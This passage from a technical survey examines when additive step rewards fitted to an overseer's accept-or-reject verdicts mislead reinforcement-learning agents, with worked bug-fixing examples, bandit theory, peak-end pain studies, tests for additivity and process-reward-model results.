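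Their simplest example has two arms with true rewards of 20 and 3 and a single feature, which is 3 for the first arm and 1 for the second. The model predicts a reward of θ times the feature. Data from the first arm alone give θ = 6.7, data from the second alone give θ = 3, and any mixture gives a value in between. Since θ is always positive, the model correctly predicts a higher reward for the first arm. The same is true if the rewards are 20 and 18, even though the model's error is then much larger than the difference between the arms.

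The same reasoning applies with d independent features, where every least-squares fit is a weighted average of the fits that pass exactly through d of the arms. If all of these exact fits rank the best arm first, every least-squares fit does too. If any of them does not, some mix of data leads to the wrong choice.

The two-bug job has three independent features (a constant and the two fixes), so each exact fit matches three of the four kinds of patch. The table shows the result with a penalty of 0.3 per fix.

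| Kind of patch missing from the data | Credits for first and second fix | Credits minus cost | What the new agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second fix | 0 and 1 | −0.3 and 0.7 | Fixes only the second bug |
| Only the first fix | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and −0.3 | Fixes only the first bug |
| Neither fix | 1 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.7 | Fixes both |
| Both fixes | 0 and 0 | −0.3 and −0.3 | Fixes neither |

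Each of the four choices looks best on some dataset. A smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the credits in the last row are 0 and any positive penalty exceeds them.

If the engineer instead gives partial marks, with 0.3 for either fix alone and 1 for both, the score is not additive, but all four exact fits give credits of either 0.3 or 0.7. With a penalty of 0.2 per fix, the new agent therefore fixes both bugs whatever the old agent did. For two subtasks, every credit in an exact fit is the true effect of one subtask, either with or without the other. So if each subtask's effect exceeds its penalty in both situations, the agent chooses the best policy whatever data the credits were fitted to. The library example shows that this simpler test fails for three subtasks, since repairing the library never lowers the verdict but can still get a credit of −1.

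### The right direction for a small change

Even when the fit ranks distant policies wrongly, it can show correctly how to improve the current one. Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters θ, and write π(a|s) for the probability that it takes action a in state s. A change in θ affects the probability of an episode only through the agent's choices, so the derivative of the episode's log probability is a sum over its steps:

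$$G=\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Statisticians call this derivative the *score function*, which has nothing to do with the overseer's score. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected verdict fastest, and it equals E[V·G]. Efroni and colleagues point out that a learner can estimate it directly from whole-episode scores. If we hold the fitted rewards fixed, their expected sum has the gradient E[(d·r̂)G]. The difference between the two gradients is

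$$\nabla_\theta E[V]-\nabla_\theta E[d\cdot\hat r]=E\big[(V-d\cdot\hat r)\,G\big]$$

Each component of G adds up numbers that depend only on the state and action at each step, so it is a weighted sum of the counts in d. The normal equations make the residual orthogonal to every count, and so to G. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and the fitted rewards have exactly the same policy gradient as the verdict.

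The proof does not assume that the verdict is additive, but it does need three other conditions:

- The data come from the current policy and are plentiful enough for their averages to have settled.
- The fit has no penalty term.
- The step reward can take a different value wherever the policy can choose differently, so it must see everything the policy sees.

This explains why the credits in the two-bug and database jobs correctly predicted the effect of a small change, even where full optimisation failed.

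Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a closely related result in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their learner approximates the value of each action, which is the total reward expected after it. If the approximation is a least-squares fit under the current policy and uses the policy's score functions as its inputs, its error is orthogonal to those functions, so the learner can use it in place of the true values and still get the exact policy gradient. They call such an approximation compatible with the policy. It only has to get the relative values of the actions in each state right, which is also why the constants in the additive fit don't matter.

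Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal, in *Natural Actor-Critic*, come even closer to the additive fit. One version of their method regresses each episode's total reward on a constant and the summed score functions. The fitted weights are the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a change by how much the policy's behaviour changes, rather than how much its parameters change. If the parameters in the two-bug job are the log-odds of making each fix, the score functions are x₁ − p₁ and x₂ − p₂. The fitted weights are then p₂ and p₁, the same credits that the additive fit gives.

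Fitting step rewards can be useful even if the verdict already gives the same gradient, because estimates from single verdicts are noisy. Sutton and colleagues note that REINFORCE, the standard method of this kind, learns much more slowly than methods with a learned value function. A learner with fitted rewards can also score extra runs by the same policy without asking the engineer, but it has to refit once the policy has changed enough to make the old credits wrong.

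### Common practices that break the gradient result

Many learners keep old episodes because verdicts are hard to obtain. Ren and colleagues store every episode in a replay buffer and fit the step rewards to random samples from it, so the data come from a mixture of past policies. This mixture did no harm in their tests, where every total was a sum of step rewards, but it can reverse the direction of learning when the verdict is conjunctive.

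For example, suppose an agent fixes each of two bugs with probability 0.5, and each fix carries a penalty of 0.3. If the credits are fitted only to data from the current policy, each is 0.5, so the agent correctly learns to fix both bugs more often. But if three quarters of the data come from an earlier policy that fixed each bug with probability 0.1, each credit is 0.295, just below the penalty. The agent then learns to fix bugs less often, even though fixing them more often would raise its expected value.

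Peters and colleagues require their learner to discard some or all of its old statistics after each change of policy. They compare the problem to fitting a line to a parabola, where the slope depends on whether the data come from the left branch, the right branch or both. A learner could instead keep the old episodes and weight each by how likely it is under the current policy relative to the policy that produced it. This weighting restores the result on average, but if the policies differ greatly, a few episodes get nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes very noisy.

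Ren and colleagues also add the variance penalty described earlier, which can make a step's credit smaller than the penalty for taking it. Their learner also fits an undiscounted sum but optimises a discounted one, so it follows the gradient of a different quantity from the one it fitted.

Another problem arises when the policy has information that the step reward lacks. A language-model agent can usually read its own transcript, so it can decide whether to fix the second bug based on whether it fixed the first. Suppose it fixes the first bug in 60% of episodes, then fixes the second in half of those episodes and a quarter of the rest. If the step reward is computed without the first file, the additive fit assigns 0.33 to fixing the first bug and 0.67 to fixing the second. Fixing only the second bug never changes the verdict, but it still raises the fitted sum by 0.67, so training makes these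 useless fixes more common.

### Refitting when two subtasks share limited effort

A natural remedy is to optimise the fitted rewards fully, collect new data and fit again. Whether this works depends on how far the policy moves each time. Suppose the agent divides a fixed amount of effort between the two bugs. It fixes them independently at rates q₁ and q₂, where q₁ + q₂ = 1, and there are no other penalties. The acceptance rate is q₁q₂, which peaks at 0.25 when the agent splits its effort evenly.

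The credit for the first fix is q₂ and the credit for the second is q₁, so the bug that got less effort has the higher credit. An agent that fully optimises these rewards, while reserving at least 5% of its effort for each bug for exploration, puts the rest into that bug and moves to rates of 0.95 and 0.05. The next fit gives the neglected bug a credit of 0.95 and the other 0.05, so the agent moves to the opposite extreme. It keeps alternating, with an acceptance rate of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 every time. An agent that started at 0.51 and 0.49, almost the best possible policy, would enter the same cycle after one update.

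Keeping all the old data does not stop the cycle. When more stored episodes favour the first bug, the second gets more credit, and vice versa. Over the long run the agent practises both bugs equally often, but each policy it uses is still extreme.

Small steps do solve the problem. If the agent changes q₁ by α times the difference between the credits, the update is

$$q_1 \leftarrow q_1+\alpha(q_2-q_1)$$

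Each refit multiplies the distance from the even split by 1 − 2α. With α = 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.95 reaches 0.55 after ten refits, where its acceptance rate is 0.248. For any α between 0 and 1, the agent approaches the even split, but at α = 1 it jumps back and forth without getting closer.

The contrast is well known in reinforcement learning. Peters and colleagues explain that when an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, a small error in the estimates can greatly change the policy, which then changes the estimates. Sutton and colleagues cite simple problems in which such methods never settle on a policy, even if they find the best approximation before each policy change. They prove that their own method converges if it refits at every policy and its steps shrink towards zero slowly enough, but only to a point where the gradient is zero. That point may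 be a poor local optimum, such as fixing neither bug in the example with costs.

### A bound on the value lost

To see how much a full optimisation can lose, we can compare the data-collecting policy μ with some other policy π. Let ρ(τ) be the probability of episode τ under π divided by its probability under μ, and let C be the largest value of this ratio. Let ε be the root-mean-square residual of the fit, that is, the square root of its mean squared error. An average under π equals an average under μ weighted by ρ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

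$$\big|E_\pi[V]-E_\pi[d\cdot\hat r]\big|=\big|E_\mu[\rho\,(V-d\cdot\hat r)]\big|\le \varepsilon\sqrt{E_\mu[\rho^2]}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

The fitted sum can therefore misjudge π by at most ε√C. Now write C* for the ratio of the truly best policy and Ĉ for the ratio of the policy with the highest fitted sum. In the worst case, the fit undervalues the first and overvalues the second, so

$$\text{lost value}\le\varepsilon\big(\sqrt{C^{*}}+\sqrt{\hat C}\big)$$

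Exact costs do not change the bound because they are the same in the true and fitted values. The table gives the bound for the two-bug job.

| Fixing rate in the data | Cost per fix | Root-mean-square residual | Bound on lost value | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the residual is 0.25 or −0.25 on every episode. An agent that always fixes both bugs produces complete patches four times as often as the old agent, so C is 4 and the bound is 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1. Since a verdict is at most 1, the bound rules out no possible loss, and the actual loss is zero. The last two rows have the same training error, yet one policy loses nothing and the other loses all of the 0.4 it could have earned. A low training error alone therefore doesn't show that a fit is safe to optimise.

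Adding subtasks does not improve the bound. For ten subtasks at a rate of 0.5, the root-mean-square residual is only 0.03, because nearly every verdict is 0 and the fit predicts almost 0. But only one episode in 1,024 is a complete run, so √C is 32 and the bound is 1.99. Long episodes cause the same problem, because the ratios multiply across choices. If a new policy makes each of 20 choices twice as likely, C is over a million.

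The bound fails when the new policy produces a kind of episode that the data lack. The ratio is then infinite, so the bound is infinite if the error is positive and undefined if the error is zero. The error is zero for the agent that always fixes the first bug before the second, and for the one that repairs the shared library. In both cases, the bound guarantees a correct ranking among policies that produce only the recorded kinds of episode, but gives no information about the missing kinds.

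### Results on misspecified linear bandits

Bandit researchers have studied whether a learner could avoid these losses by choosing its own data. Their work is closely related because Efroni and colleagues show that learning from additive episode scores in a known environment is a linear bandit problem. As in regression, a linear bandit is misspecified when its true rewards are not linear in the features.

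Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that any algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate when rewards are linear can fail when just one arm departs from the linear pattern. On at least one such problem, the algorithm's average loss per round never shrinks to zero. To be efficient on linear problems, the algorithm must try some of the apparently poor arms very rarely. If one of those arms is actually the best, the algorithm tries it too rarely to detect this.

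A conjunctive verdict has this form. With ten subtasks, the verdict is 0 for 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, which a linear function fits exactly, and 1 for the complete run. A learner that relies on additivity to avoid trying every combination may never try the complete run. However, the theorem shows only that each algorithm fails on some problem. Once the data contain a few successes, the credits often point towards the complete run.

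*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) considers rewards that are within ε of a linear function for every arm. A learner may need exponentially many trials in the number of features d to find an arm whose reward is within about ε of the best. If it accepts a loss slightly above 2ε(1 + √(2d)), it needs only roughly 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen trials when the rewards are noiseless. For 20 yes-or-no choices and an ε of 0.01, that means about 110 trials instead of 1,048,576, and a loss of at most about 0.15. Near-additive scores are therefore useful, provided they are near-additive on every kind of episode.

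Conjunctive verdicts are far from meeting this requirement. If ten runs each miss a different one of ten subtasks, each subtask is done in 90% of the runs. The same is true of a group in which 90% of runs complete every subtask and 10% complete none. An additive function must therefore give both groups the same average, but their average verdicts are 0 and 0.9. The function must then be wrong by at least 0.45 on some run, and with an error that large, the guarantee of Lattimore and colleagues allows a loss greater than 1.

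Ordinary machine learning can seem less vulnerable because a standard regression is judged by its average error on new data from the same source, and that error does not include the extra factor of √d. A learner that searches for the highest prediction is exposed to the largest error, which may occur on an episode that is rare in the data.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, replace the uniform limit on error with a separate limit for each arm, equal to a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the gap between that arm's true reward and the best one. They prove that the linear function then has the same best arms as the true rewards. For a verdict of 0 or 1, the step rewards must therefore sum to exactly 1 on every accepted run and to strictly between −1 and 1 on every rejected one.

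A credit of 0.1 for each of ten required subtasks meets this condition, because a complete run scores 1 and any other run scores at most 0.9. No additive function meets it for the date-format job or the database job, because no set of step rewards in either job ranks every accepted run above every rejected one.

The condition shows that a harmless additive function exists for the ten-subtask job, but least squares may not find it. At a completion rate of 0.9, for instance, the fit gives a complete run 0.74 instead of 1. The condition also applies only to runs that the agent can produce at will. When success is uncertain, equal credits can still favour nine certain subtasks over an 85% chance of all ten. The regret guarantees of Liu and colleagues require the fraction to be small, on the order of 1/√d, which is about 0.3 for ten subtasks if we ignore constants. The smallest fraction any additive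 function can achieve for this job is 0.82.

All the positive results depend on knowing something about how far the rewards depart from linearity. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for learners that look for every arm close to the best. A learner that knows an upper limit on the departure can widen its margins of error to allow for it. Without that limit, a learner that knows the model is wrong gains no reliable advantage from the linear structure over treating each arm separately. For step rewards, such a limit has to come from the overseer's verdicts, including verdicts on kinds of episode that the current agent rarely produces.

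## Testing whether an overseer's verdicts add up

Before fitting any rewards, a designer can check whether an overseer's verdicts are additive by asking the overseer to judge a few well-chosen episodes. The check seems worth making because psychological research suggests that people rarely judge a whole experience by adding up its parts.

### How people judge whole experiences

Much of the evidence comes from studies of pain, where a sum would be a natural measure because a longer painful episode contains more pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 seconds more while it warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of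 the short one and more. But when the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one, as did 24 of 37 in a second version of the experiment.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. The choice alone doesn't rule out that the students added up the value of each moment, because the last 30 seconds could have had a positive value. The researchers doubt this because they believe the students would have preferred a dry towel at that point.

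They also describe an experiment by Varey and Kahneman that is harder to reconcile with a sum. Participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. They found the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Under the peak-end rule, adding the 4 lowers the overall judgement from 8 to 6, but adding a 4 to an episode with a single rating of 2 raises the judgement from 2 to 4. In a sum, adding a 4 would change both judgements by the same amount. The peak and the end together explained 94% of the variance in participants' judgements, and duration added only 3 percentage points.

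In an early study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, Redelmeier and Kahneman had patients rate their pain every minute. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how patients later judged them. The physician and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the ratings, and their judgements too depended mostly on the worst and last moments, not on duration. Among these studies, the physician and nurse's judgements are the closest to an overseer judging someone else's episode.

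*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), a later randomised trial of 682 patients, tested whether a milder ending makes people remember the procedure as less unpleasant. For about half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which hurts less than the rest of the procedure. These patients rated the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and the whole procedure at 4.4 for discomfort, compared with 4.9. More of them returned for another colonoscopy (53% against 48%), but that difference was significant only after adjustment for medical history and findings.

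The extended procedures were only about a minute longer on average, so comparing the groups provides little evidence about the effect of duration. The correlations across all patients are more informative. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with final pain and 0.10 with duration. Average pain and duration were unrelated. Given the spread of the data, exact reports of total pain (average pain multiplied by duration) would have had a correlation of about 0.66 with both average pain and duration. Random memory errors would lower both correlations by the same proportion, so the observed 0.56 and 0.10 fit an average much better than a sum.

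*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. The peak-end rule correlated at 0.58 with people's overall judgements, about as strongly as the plain average did, and duration had almost no effect. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) notes that the peak mattered more than the end. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give special weight to endings. Endings may matter even less in ordinary life. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which people largely ignored the end of a day when they judged it. The duration-weighted average of their feelings best predicted their judgements.

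### What the pain studies imply for expert verdicts

When an overseer scores episodes by averaging the values of their steps, additive step rewards can still fit the scores if all episodes have the same number of steps, because the average is then the sum divided by a constant. If lengths vary, the same step counts for less in a longer episode, so no fixed step rewards can reproduce the scores.

The studies apply less directly to an engineer who reads a patch, because she can reread it and run the tests, whereas a patient has only a memory. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer trial a mistake, but an engineer who rejects a half-finished patch is applying a sensible standard. Her verdicts would not be additive even if her judgement were perfect. Memory biases are a second possible cause of non-additive verdicts, and they probably matter most when an overseer watches a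 long run once and then scores it.

Attention may also limit what such an overseer remembers. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, showed people sequences of seven numbers. Those who knew they would only have to recall the numbers remembered 61% of them, while those who might have to value the sequence instead remembered 50%. An expert forming a verdict may therefore remember individual steps less accurately.

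Direct evidence on verdicts about agents is scarce. Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule as a reason to doubt the sum assumption, but they used computed scores because experiments with people are costly. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* and propose a model that learns how much each step counts. They too tested it on formulas, such as the sum of squared step rewards, rather than human verdicts. A designer therefore has to test whether their own overseer's verdicts fit the sum assumption.

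### Cross-differences between two subtasks

The most direct test changes two subtasks and keeps everything else in the episode the same. Write V(1,0) for the verdict when the agent does only the first, and so on. The *cross-difference* is

$$\Delta=V(1,1)-V(1,0)-V(0,1)+V(0,0)$$

The interaction between two subtasks measures how much the effect of one on the verdict changes when the agent also does the other. It is 0 if the verdict is additive, 1 if the engineer requires both subtasks, and −1 if either is enough. In the date-format job, where 1 means that a subtask uses day-first dates, it is 2.

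The test uses four verdicts, but sometimes three are enough. If the engineer accepts the complete patch (1) and rejects both single-fix patches (0 each), her verdicts can be additive only if she scores the empty patch −1, which she cannot do.

If every combination of subtasks is possible, an additive accept-or-reject verdict can depend on at most one subtask. If two subtasks each changed the verdict, each credit would have to be 1 or −1, and their combinations would produce at least three different sums, but there are only two verdicts. For such verdicts, the sign and size of the cross-difference are more useful than the fact that it isn't zero, because they show whether both subtasks are required, either one is enough, or the two have to match. Additivity is more realistic for graded scores, such as marks out of ten.

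A cross-difference can miss an interaction if the designer chooses the rest of the episode badly. Suppose ten subtasks are all required. If one of the eight outside the tested pair is missing, the engineer rejects all four patches and the cross-difference is 0. The designer should therefore start from an accepted run and remove subtasks from it. Checking all 45 pairs this way takes 56 verdicts: one on the complete run, ten on runs that lack one subtask and 45 on runs that lack two.

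Averaging over different backgrounds can also hide an interaction. Suppose the engineer accepts a patch if it contains at least two of three repairs. The cross-difference for the first two repairs is 1 if the third is missing and −1 if it is present. If both cases are equally common, the average is 0.

### Swapping the order of steps

To test whether order matters, the designer asks for verdicts on two episodes that contain the same steps in a different order. Any difference between noiseless verdicts rules out additivity, as it does for the database job. The test requires two verdicts, or only one new verdict if the overseer has already judged one of the episodes.

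The two-bug job passes every swap test because both orders contain both fixes. A swap can also fail to reveal an order requirement if the engineer rejects both versions. If three steps must occur in one exact order, only 5 of the 15 pairs of orders include the accepted one, so a random pair reveals the requirement a third of the time.

Reversing an accepted run completely takes fewer verdicts, because it breaks every "X before Y" requirement at once and a single verdict can test them all. If the engineer rejects the reversed run, smaller swaps can show which pair of steps matters. Some runs can't be reversed, since an agent can't test code it hasn't written yet. The step reward's input for each step must also be the same in both orders, or additive rewards could explain the difference in verdicts.

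### Comparing credits from two policies

The refit test compares credits fitted to data from two policies. If the verdict is additive and both datasets are varied enough to determine the credits, the two sets of credits should match apart from noise. The test needs no new verdicts if the learner has already collected enough under an old and a new policy.

Otherwise, the number of verdicts needed depends on how much the policies differ. Agents A and B from the earlier example had credits of 0.2 and 0.9 for the first fix. By the usual large-sample formula, about 25 verdicts per agent give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one agent fixes each bug half the time and the other 60% of the time, the credits differ by only 0.1, and the same chance of detection requires about 400 verdicts per agent.

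Credits from two agents can also agree when the verdict is not additive. When any two of three repairs are enough, the credit for a repair is the chance that the agent makes exactly one of the other two. If the agent makes each repair independently with probability p, this chance is 2p(1−p), which is 0.42 for both p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. Two agents that never attempt the second bug before fixing the first would also produce identical credits, whatever their success rates.

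The test can also flag an additive verdict as non-additive. The variance penalty in randomized return decomposition makes credits depend on the policy even when the verdict is additive, so the designer should use plain least squares here.

### Patterns in the residuals

The residual test also reuses existing verdicts. The designer groups episodes by the number of subtasks done and looks at the average residual in each group. An interaction shows up as a bend in these averages. They cannot rise or fall steadily in the data used for the fit, because the normal equations make the residual uncorrelated with each step count and therefore with their total.

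The table shows the pattern for ten required subtasks, each done independently at a rate of 0.9.

| Subtasks done | Share of episodes | Verdict | Fitted sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 19.4% | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0 | −0.81 | 0.81 |

The largest errors are in the rarest episodes, so they add little to the overall error. A small residual is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts are additive, unless the data include the combinations that would expose an interaction. For example, the residual is zero everywhere for the agent that fixes the two bugs strictly in order.

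Grouping episodes by the number of subtasks completed can also cancel opposite errors. Suppose an overseer gives half a mark if two repairs are both present, and another half if at least one of two others is present. If the agent makes each of the four repairs independently and at the same rate, the average residual is zero for every number of repairs made, even though the additive fit misjudges individual episodes. Plotting the residual against each pair of repairs would reveal both interactions.

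### Separating noise from interaction

Suppose the engineer gives the wrong verdict on one patch in ten, at random. On average, this shrinks a cross-difference of 1 to 0.8 and leaves a cross-difference of 0 unchanged. But with a single set of four verdicts, the observed cross-difference is nonzero 31% of the time even if her standard depends only on the first bug and is therefore additive. Taking the majority of three independent readings of each patch reduces this to 10%, but requires 12 verdicts instead of 4.

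Repeated readings also help with the residual test, because half the average squared difference between two readings of the same episode estimates the noise variance. In the two-bug job, with both rates at 0.5 and one wrong verdict in ten, the mean squared residual is 0.13. Repeated readings would show that 0.09 of this is noise, and the remaining 0.04 comes from the interaction. Statisticians call this comparison of residual and noise a *lack-of-fit test*.

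The readings have to be independent. An engineer who remembers a patch may repeat her first verdict, and a second engineer may apply a different standard. If two engineers consistently disagree about the same kind of patch, the designer has two overseers to model, and averaging more readings will not remove the difference.

### How to spend twelve verdicts

Suppose a job has five subtasks: back up a database, convert it, repair a query, write a test and update the documentation. The designer can collect only 12 verdicts. It is better to start from a complete run and edit it than to use 12 random episodes, because if the agent does each subtask half the time, there is only a 32% chance that any of the random episodes will be complete.

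The first eight verdicts follow a fixed plan, and the designer chooses the other four after seeing the results. The right-hand column gives one possible set of answers.

| Episode sent to the engineers | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run, read by two engineers | 2 | Both accept |
| Complete run without one subtask, for each of the five | 5 | Rejected without the backup, conversion or query repair; accepted without the test or documentation |
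| Complete run in reverse order | 1 | Rejected |
| Run without both the test and the documentation | 1 | Rejected |
| Complete run with only the backup and conversion swapped | 1 | Rejected |
| Second readings of the previous two episodes | 2 | Both rejected again |

If these verdicts are correct, they rule out additivity once the engineers have rejected two runs that each lack just one subtask. The later verdicts show how the subtasks interact. The test and the documentation can replace each other, since the engineers accept a run with either but reject one with neither, and the cross-difference is −1. The verdict on the swapped run shows that the backup must come before the conversion.

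Those two episodes get second readings because each conclusion depends on a single rejection. The three rejections for a missing subtask support one another, at least on the question of additivity. But if each verdict is wrong one time in ten, the chance of at least one error among the five runs that lack a single subtask is 41%. The designer can reduce this risk without collecting more verdicts by asking the engineers beforehand which parts are essential and reviewing any verdict that contradicts their answer.

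The plan covers only 7 of the 32 combinations of subtasks and 3 of the 120 orders in which the agent could do all five. For example, it would miss a rule that excuses a missing backup when the run also skips the conversion. To catch that exception, the designer would need a verdict on a run that skips both steps, which could replace one of the second readings.

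## Combining step scores by a rule other than addition

If the tests show that every subtask is required, a designer can still score each step but replace the plain sum with another rule. The learner can predict the verdict from the product of the scores, the lowest score, or a weighted sum with learned weights. Such rules can match verdicts that no plain sum can. But standard reinforcement learning still adds up the step scores it receives, so a better fit does not by itself give the agent a better goal.

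### A product fitted to the two-bug verdict

In the two-bug example, we can give each fix and each skip a score between 0 and 1 and predict the verdict by multiplying the two scores in an episode. The engineer accepts a patch with both fixes, so each fix must score 1. She rejects a patch with only one fix, whichever bug it fixes, so each skip must score 0. These scores also give the correct verdict of 0 when the agent fixes neither bug.

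The error is zero on every kind of patch, so it doesn't matter how often each kind occurs. Agents A and B, whose additive credits for the first fix were 0.2 and 0.9, now get identical scores.

The data must still contain all three informative kinds of patch. If the agent attempts the second bug only after fixing the first, no patch has the second fix alone, and the score for skipping the first bug can be anything from 0 to 1. A few examples are enough, though. If 1% of episodes contain only the second fix, the product correctly gives those patches 0, whereas the additive fit gave them 0.92. With ten required subtasks, the informative episodes are the complete run and the ten runs that miss exactly one subtask, or 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

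A skipped subtask has to appear as a step with its own score. Otherwise, if the agent stops after the first fix and never opens the second file, the product contains only one factor, equal to 1, and wrongly predicts acceptance.

Noisy verdicts make the fitted scores depend somewhat on the data again. If one verdict in ten is wrong, the average verdict is 0.9 for a complete patch and 0.1 for any other. Scores that match the averages for patches with at least one fix then predict 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.01, for a patch with neither, so no product fits all four averages. The learner can correct this by also fitting a constant and a scale factor, since 0.1 plus 0.8 times the original product matches all four exactly.

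Taking the lowest score gives the same predictions as the product when every score is 0 or 1, but not for scores in between. Ten steps that each score 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of 0.35. The product makes sense if the scores are independent chances that each step is right, and the minimum makes sense if the overseer judges a run by its worst step.

Neither rule helps when the verdict has a different form. Both ignore order, so they cannot separate the two database runs. They also fail on the date-format job, because matching the verdicts on the two accepted patches requires all four scores to be above 0, while matching those on the mixed patches requires at least one score to be 0. For the policy that chose day-first at rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the best product has a mean squared error of 0.24, slightly worse than the additive fit's 0.23. Several sets of scores tie for this minimum.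 One predicts 1 for the day-first patch and 0 for the rest, but another gives its highest prediction, 0.61, to a mixed patch that the engineer always rejects.

### Mathematical solutions judged by their weakest step

Jia and colleagues use a weakest-link rule to train process reward models for mathematics, with labels only for whether the final answer is correct. They assume that a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are correct.

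Their method treats this as *multiple instance learning*, in which a learner gets labels for groups of items, called bags, and has to work out labels for the single items, called instances. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Early and colleagues had already used this framework for episodes with scores.

Here, "positive" means containing an error. The bag is a whole solution, and each instance is a *prefix*, the solution up to a given step. Jia and colleagues use prefixes because it is unclear what it means for a step to be correct after an earlier one has gone wrong. A prefix with an error stays wrong however it continues, so the solution's label is the maximum of its prefix labels.

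The most direct approach is to predict an error probability for each prefix and take the highest as the prediction for the solution. When Jia and colleagues tried this *max pooling*, the model's ability to find errors first improved, then collapsed as it turned from a process reward model into an outcome model, which judges only finished answers. In wrong solutions, it gave nearly every prefix before the last an error probability close to 0. The last prefix is the whole solution, so a model can match every verdict by judging that prefix alone.

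Their replacement, *softmax-weighted-sum pooling*, gives every prefix some weight, and more weight to those with a higher predicted error probability p:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

As in PURE, a small temperature α brings the pooled value close to the extreme, here the maximum, and a large α brings it close to the plain average. The learner compares the pooled value with the verdict on the solution using cross-entropy, a loss that grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

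The next table shows the pooled value for wrong ten-step solutions when the model assigns an error probability of 1 to some prefixes and 0 to the others.

| First error | Prefixes marked as wrong | Pooled value, α = 0.2 | Pooled value, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | Steps 3 to 10 (correct) | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Step 3 | Step 10 only | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Step 10 | Step 10 only (correct) | 0.94 | 0.23 |
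| Step 10 | All ten | 1 | 1 |

Since these solutions are wrong, a pooled value closer to 1 means a lower loss. In the first two rows, a higher temperature greatly strengthens the incentive to mark every wrong prefix, which counteracts the collapse. But in the last two rows, it also strengthens the incentive to mark correct prefixes as wrong.

### The consistency theorem and its conditions

Jia and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the expected loss has a single minimum, at the true prefix labels, ignoring prefixes with zero probability. The theorem assumes that solutions have at most N steps and that verdicts follow the weakest-link rule. It also assumes that, for some fixed M and any set of correct prefixes, solutions containing one of those prefixes are wrong at most M times as often as they are right.

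The data-collecting policy therefore still matters. If it never solves a problem, any correct first steps on that problem appear only in wrong solutions, and the assumption fails. The verdicts then give the learner no evidence that those steps were right.

The proof requires α to be below 1/(2(u + 1)), where u solves ueᵘ = (N − 1)/e. This limit is 0.24 for solutions of up to ten steps, and a large M can lower it further. It never exceeds 0.5, so the theorem does not cover the main experiments, which used α = 1.

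Above the limit, the model can start to mark correct prefixes as wrong. Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and share nine correct steps, and the wrong ones err only at the tenth. Jia and colleagues hold the weights constant when they calculate each update. If the model starts from the true labels, a wrong solution then pushes the error probability of each shared prefix up with a strength of e^(−1/α), and a right solution pushes it down with a strength of 1/10. The upward push is 0.37 at α = 1, which is enough to cause the mislabeling, but only 0.007 at α = 0.2. The two pushes balance at about α = 0.43.

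### Results on finding errors and choosing answers

Jia and colleagues trained their model, LCA, on 445,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset, using only the final-answer labels. They tested it mainly on ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark that Cheng and colleagues also used.

| Method | Source of step scores | Average F1, Llama-3.2-3B | Average F1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
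| ImplicitPRM | Sum fitted to final answers | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| MathShepherd | Sampled continuations | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| SCAN | Sampled continuations, with noise reduction | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| OmegaPRM | Sampled continuations, with tree search | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| PQM | Ranking of steps around an estimated first error | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| LCA | Softmax-weighted sum fitted to final answers | 37.6 | 40.2 |

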